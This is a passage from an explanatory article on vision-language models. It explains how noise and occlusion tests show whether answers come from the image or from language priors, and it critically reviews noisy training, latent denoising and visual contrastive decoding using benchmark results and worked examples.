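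| black | black | black | white | brown | The model uses the coat, but another clue supports "black" when the cow is hidden. |
| black | brown | black | black | brown | The model uses something in the cow's region other than its color, such as its breed, or the edit failed. |
| black | black | black | black | brown | The answer comes from the image, but from somewhere other than the cow. |
| brown | brown | brown | brown | brown | The prior determines the answer. The model may have failed to see the color or failed to use it. |

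The white cow is the most informative condition because a model that uses the cow's color should change its answer to "white". When the cow is covered, we can predict only that "black" will become less likely, which a general disturbance could also cause.

Probabilities make the comparison more precise. Suppose the probability of "black" is 0.90 with the clean image, 0.80 with the fence covered and 0.15 with the cow covered. Covering the cow lowers the probability by 0.75 and covering the fence lowers it by 0.10, so about 0.65 of that 0.75 drop is specific to the cow. This assumes that a patch of noise is equally disruptive in both places, which may not be true if the cow is in the middle of the picture. Covering several irrelevant regions, one at a time, would show how much the disruption varies between regions.

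The experimenter should repeat these tests on many photographs and count how often each pattern occurs before averaging the results. If the coat determines the answer in half of the photographs and the background determines it in the other half, the average will look like moderate reliance on the coat in all of them. Covering a quarter, then half, then all of the cow with noise would also show whether the answer shifts gradually as the evidence disappears or changes as soon as any noise appears.

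## Can noise be used to make answers more reliable?

Researchers have also tried using noise to make answers more reliable. Some add it during training so that the model learns to answer despite it. Others, without retraining the model, run it on both the clean image and a noisy copy, and correct the answer by comparing the two runs.

### Training on noisy embeddings

Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, added noise while fine-tuning UNITER, an earlier model that processes an image and a question together. UNITER's image embeddings represent regions marked by an object detector rather than square patches. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss L on noisy examples:

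min_θ E[ L( f_θ(v + δ, w), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here v stands for the image embeddings, w for the word embeddings and y for the correct answer. A second version adds the noise to w instead. The researchers set σ to 0.5 and added noise to half the training examples.

A model can adapt to Gaussian noise because the noise always comes from the same distribution. For their stronger method, MANGO, Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to turn random numbers into noise that disrupts UNITER's answers as much as possible, while training UNITER to withstand it. They regularly replaced this network with a new one. UNITER's loss also included the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers with and without noise, which penalizes changes caused by the noise. MANGO also blanks out random image regions and inserts mask tokens into the question.

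These are some of the results for the smaller UNITER model, in percent:

| Training | Accuracy on reworded questions | Answers that changed after an irrelevant object was removed | Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.56 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Gaussian noise on the image | 65.17 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Learned noise on the image | 65.42 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Full MANGO, image and words | 65.80 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

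Gaussian noise on the image had almost no effect except on reworded questions. The learned noise worked better even though it was probably much weaker. It had a length of 1, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 14 in an embedding of 768 numbers. The direction of the noise must therefore matter more than its size.

MANGO set new records on seven of nine robustness benchmarks, but much of the improvement came from UNITER. On reworded questions, the larger UNITER model beat the previous best system by 11.05 points without MANGO and by 11.74 points with it.

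### Learning to recover clean features

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, give the model a second task besides answering: working out what the corrupted visual tokens originally contained. Each training step works as follows:

1. A frozen image encoder computes the patch embeddings, and a small network converts them into visual tokens z.
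2. The method picks 10 percent of the tokens for noise, favoring patches that matter most to the encoder, and 2 percent for masking, favoring the least important of the rest. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, that is 57 noised and 11 masked.
3. Each noised token becomes (1 − τ)z + τε, where ε is Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and τ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. The method also adds a learned vector that indicates how strong the noise is. A learned mask vector replaces each masked token.
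4. The language model processes the sequence. Halfway through its layers, a small decoder tries to predict the clean encoder features at the corrupted positions.
5. The training loss combines the usual loss on the answer with three losses on these predictions. They reward matching each patch's clean features, preserving the similarities between patches, and telling each patch apart from the others.

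After training, the noise, masks and decoder are no longer needed, so the model runs at its usual speed.

The noise is fairly mild. The calibration by Hegde and colleagues implies that a typical entry in LLaVA-1.6's visual tokens is about 0.29. If LLaVA-1.5's entries are similar in size, even the strongest training noise leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the clean and noisy tokens.

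Parikh and colleagues trained three models with and without the method and tested them on 18 benchmarks. With clean images, the method improved 15, 18 and 17 of the scores. They then corrupted the pixels with noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and the method helped in every comparison on the 11 benchmarks they used. Here are some accuracies with clean images and with noise at the highest severity:

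| Model and benchmark | Standard, clean | Standard, noisy | Denoising, clean | Denoising, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VQA v2 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 | 47.3 | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ChartQA | 83.0 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 26.1 |

The training corrupts visual tokens and the test corrupts pixels, so the models hadn't trained on the same kind of damage they were tested on. But much of their advantage on corrupted images also appears on clean ones. On GQA, for example, Qwen2.5-VL's lead is 6.4 points with corrupted images and 4.4 points with clean ones. The method also can't restore lost details. On ChartQA, which requires reading charts, both versions lost about 60 points when the images were corrupted.

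It's also doubtful how much the noise contributes. Parikh and colleagues tested variants of the method using a cheaper form of fine-tuning. They give the scores for noise alone and masking alone as percentages of the full method's, converted here to ordinary scores:

| Benchmark, clean images | Standard | Noise and masking | Noise only | Masking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
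| POPE | 87.5 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| MMBench | 64.9 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| NaturalBench | 14.9 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 15.3 |

Noise alone did not beat standard training on any of these four, while masking alone gave more than half of the full method's gain on each. But the differences are small and may vary from one training run to the next. Dividing the noise strengths into 16 levels instead of 8 lowered the full method's NaturalBench score from 15.6 to 13.6, below the score from standard training. Either the results depend a lot on chance or the chosen settings suit these benchmarks. Repeating the training with several random seeds would help show which explanation is right.

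### Subtracting the noisy answer

Visual contrastive decoding requires no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model once on the clean image and once on a copy with Gaussian noise on its pixels. They then combine the raw scores s for each possible next token y:

s_new(y) = (1 + α) · s_clean(y) − α · s_noisy(y)

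This subtraction favors answers that the clean image supports more than the noisy one does. The assumption is that noise hides the visual evidence and leaves the language prior, which the subtraction then removes. In an example from Leng and colleagues, a model is given an image of a black banana, and "yellow" and "green" become more likely as the noise increases.

Suppose a model gives "black" a score of 2.0 and "yellow" 2.4 for the clean image, so it wrongly answers "yellow". For the noisy image, the scores are 0.5 and 2.2. If α = 1, the new scores are 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "black" and 2 × 2.4 − 2.2 = 2.6 for "yellow". If only these two answers are considered, the probability of "black" rises from 40 to 71 percent.

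Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state exactly when this works: going from the noisy image to the clean one must raise the correct answer's score by more than the wrong answer's. In the banana example, the scores rise by 1.5 and 0.2. These invented cases show what happens otherwise, again with α = 1:

| Case | Correct minus wrong, clean | Correct minus wrong, noisy | After subtraction | Probability of the correct answer |
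|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black banana, noise reveals the prior | −0.4 | −1.7 | 0.9 | 40% → 71% |
| Black banana, noise lowers both scores equally | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 40% → 40% |
| Yellow banana in odd lighting | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% |
| "Is there a spoon?", no spoon | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 62% → 27% |

In the last two cases, the model is more confident in the correct answer with the noisy image than with the clean one, so the subtraction penalizes that answer. Because the prior is often right, removing it can make answers less accurate.

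The language prior also helps keep sentences grammatical. *ClearSight* (2025) lists disrupted coherence and extra computing time as drawbacks of contrastive decoding. To limit the disruption, Leng and colleagues allow only tokens whose probability with the clean image is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative, M3ID, that uses a run with no image. This measures the language prior more directly, but subtracting it can still penalize a correct answer.

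### A push toward "yes"

Leng and colleagues reported large gains on POPE. With COCO photographs and randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. But the baseline model sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that the rule against unlikely tokens can remove errors without any subtraction. In one example, the model gives "no", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so random sampling gets the question wrong 8.8 percent of the time. The rule removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", leaving only the correct answer.

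On photographs from GQA, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 percent on the easiest set of questions, in which absent objects were chosen at random. The full method reached 86.6 percent, so the rule accounts for only a little over half of the improvement on that set. On the two harder sets, the rule alone came within 0.1 points of the full method and accounts for most of the improvement.

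Yin and colleagues also had the model always choose its most likely answer, so the rule had almost no effect. The subtraction then raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on the COCO questions and lowered it from 80.9 to 78.0 percent on the hardest GQA questions. It produced more "yes" answers on both sets. This helped on COCO, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but hurt on GQA, where it had already answered "yes" slightly too often.

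Visual contrastive decoding pushes answers toward "yes" because the noisy image makes the model answer "no" more often. On the COCO questions, "yes" answers fell from 39.2 percent with clean images to 28.2 percent with noisy ones. Lan and colleagues similarly found that most of their models almost never answer "yes" about a black picture. The assumption that noise brings out hallucinated objects fails here, since the model mostly answers that the object is absent when the image is noisy. A crude rule that changed close calls to "yes" reached 89.6 percent on the same COCO questions, more than visual contrastive decoding.

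The subtraction didn't help with captions either. When the model always chose its most likely word, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes" and tested whether contrastive decoding's subtraction lowered the score for "yes" more when the object was absent. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct "yes", it lowered the wrong one more 52.3 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Yet a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal states whether the object was present. In captions, random noise of similar size worked at least as well as the subtraction.

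Contrastive decoding may work better with a different comparison run. In tests by Chen and colleagues, visual contrastive decoding raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4 to 76.6 percent but also raised incorrect ones from 8.1 to 10.4 percent, so overall accuracy stayed at 83.1 percent. A related method, AvisC, instead alters the visual tokens based on the model's attention. It raised correct "yes" answers to 76.0 percent and lowered incorrect ones to 7.0 percent, whereas a general bias toward "yes" would not lower incorrect ones.

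### More tolerance or more use of the image?

A model may do better on corrupted images because it has learned to extract more information from them, or because it has learned to rely on the question instead, which the corruption leaves intact. Better performance on corrupted images therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on images.

Training with noise on the image alone can reward the second strategy. Suppose a simple model predicts a number as a·x + b·t, where x is what the image shows and t is a guess from the question. The image is always right, the guess has a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with the truth, and both have a variance of 1. Without noise, the best weights are a = 1 and b = 0. If training adds noise with standard deviation σ to x, they become

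a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + σ²) and b = ρ(1 − a)

With σ = 0.5, a falls to 0.59 and b rises to 0.33. The average squared error on noisy images drops from 0.25 to 0.15, so the model tolerates noise better, but it gives the image 41 percent less weight.

MANGO's reward for keeping the same answer under noise has a similar weakness, because a model that ignored the image would receive the full reward. The loss on wrong answers counteracts this, but only when the model can't get the answer from the question alone. The results on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers differ between training and testing, suggest that MANGO did little to weaken the prior. MANGO did better on CV-VQA, a set of counting questions in which editing the image removes one of the counted objects, so the correct answer drops by one. It lowered the rate of inconsistent answers from 40.67 to 38.11 percent, an improvement that a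 model can't achieve by ignoring the image.

Unlike MANGO, latent denoising prevents the model from using the question to recover the clean features, because the visual tokens come before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones. The model can still answer without using the recovered features.

Some of the stability that Parikh and colleagues report probably has little to do with vision. LLaVA-1.5 trained with latent denoising scored 36.2 percent on clean MMMU images and 37.3 percent under the strongest noise. On ScienceQA, it scored 69.2 percent on clean images and 69.4 percent under the strongest blur. A model that answered mostly from the text would also score about the same on clean and corrupted images. Testing the model without images, both with and without this training, would show whether the training helps it gain more from images or only guess better without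 them.

NaturalBench is a better test of whether a model relies on the image. It pairs each question with two images that have different answers, and a model scores only if it answers two such questions correctly for both images, so a model that ignores the images scores zero. Latent denoising raised the scores of the three models by 2.4, 0.9 and 2.2 points. It may have slightly increased their use of the image, but the variation between training setups makes this uncertain.

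To train a model directly to rely on the image, researchers would have to reward it for changing its answer when the relevant content changes, as well as for keeping its answer stable otherwise. For example, the model should still answer "brown" when noise covers the fence beside a brown cow, but answer "white" when the cow is edited to be white. Researchers would still need a control with irrelevant regions, as in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues.
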